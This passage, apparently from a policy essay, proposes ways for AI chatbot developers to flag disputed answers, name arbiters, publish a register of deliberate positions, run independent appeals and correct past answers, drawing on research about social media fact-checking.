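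If a chatbot marked only a few answers as disputed, users might assume that someone had checked all the others. Drolsbach and colleagues found a similar effect when they put expert flags on misleading posts: people rated the *unflagged* posts 5.2 points less misleading than they would have otherwise. With explanatory notes, the effect was 3.2 points. The unflagged posts were not misleading, so the effect did no harm in the experiment. A chatbot, however, would have to show which answers an arbiter had checked and which nobody had.

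For common questions, the answer could name the arbiter. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism could read that large studies have found no link, that the American Academy of Pediatrics agrees, and that the CDC changed its position in November 2025 without new evidence of a link. This short answer lets a parent who disagrees see which body they are disagreeing with.

A developer often can't tell which training examples produced a particular answer. For verdicts that enter through training, it could instead publish a register of the disputed claims on which it has deliberately taken a position, with the arbiter, main evidence and date for each verdict. It could add its instructions to raters and test results showing whether the current model gives the listed answers. The register would miss positions that nobody chose on purpose, such as a hedged answer that raters happened to prefer,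 so outsiders should be able to submit questions and the developer should publish the model's answers.

Martel similarly told Glauser (2026), in an interview for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that people are likely to trust crowdsourced community notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable. Glauser adds that researchers know far less about how the public views AI fact-checking, so nobody can yet say how much a register would help.

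Appeals need different rules for a chatbot than for a social media platform. On Facebook, the author of a labelled post knew about the verdict and could dispute it. A chatbot's answer has no such author, and the person it misleads is the least likely to notice the error. Anyone should therefore be able to appeal, including researchers who find a pattern across thousands of answers. Someone other than the developer and the original arbiter should decide each appeal and publish the reasons by a fixed deadline.

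If the appeal succeeds, the developer could correct the chatbot's instructions or sources within days, and correct the training data before training the next model. The developer should then test the question in several wordings and languages, because a fix that works for "Do vaccines cause autism?" may fail for "Is it safe to vaccinate my son?"

Correcting old answers is harder. Meta notified people who had shared a post that fact-checkers later rated false. An AI company could add a correction to saved conversations, but it would have to search people's medical questions to find the ones that need correcting, and many users would object. If people have downloaded a model to run on their own computers, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.
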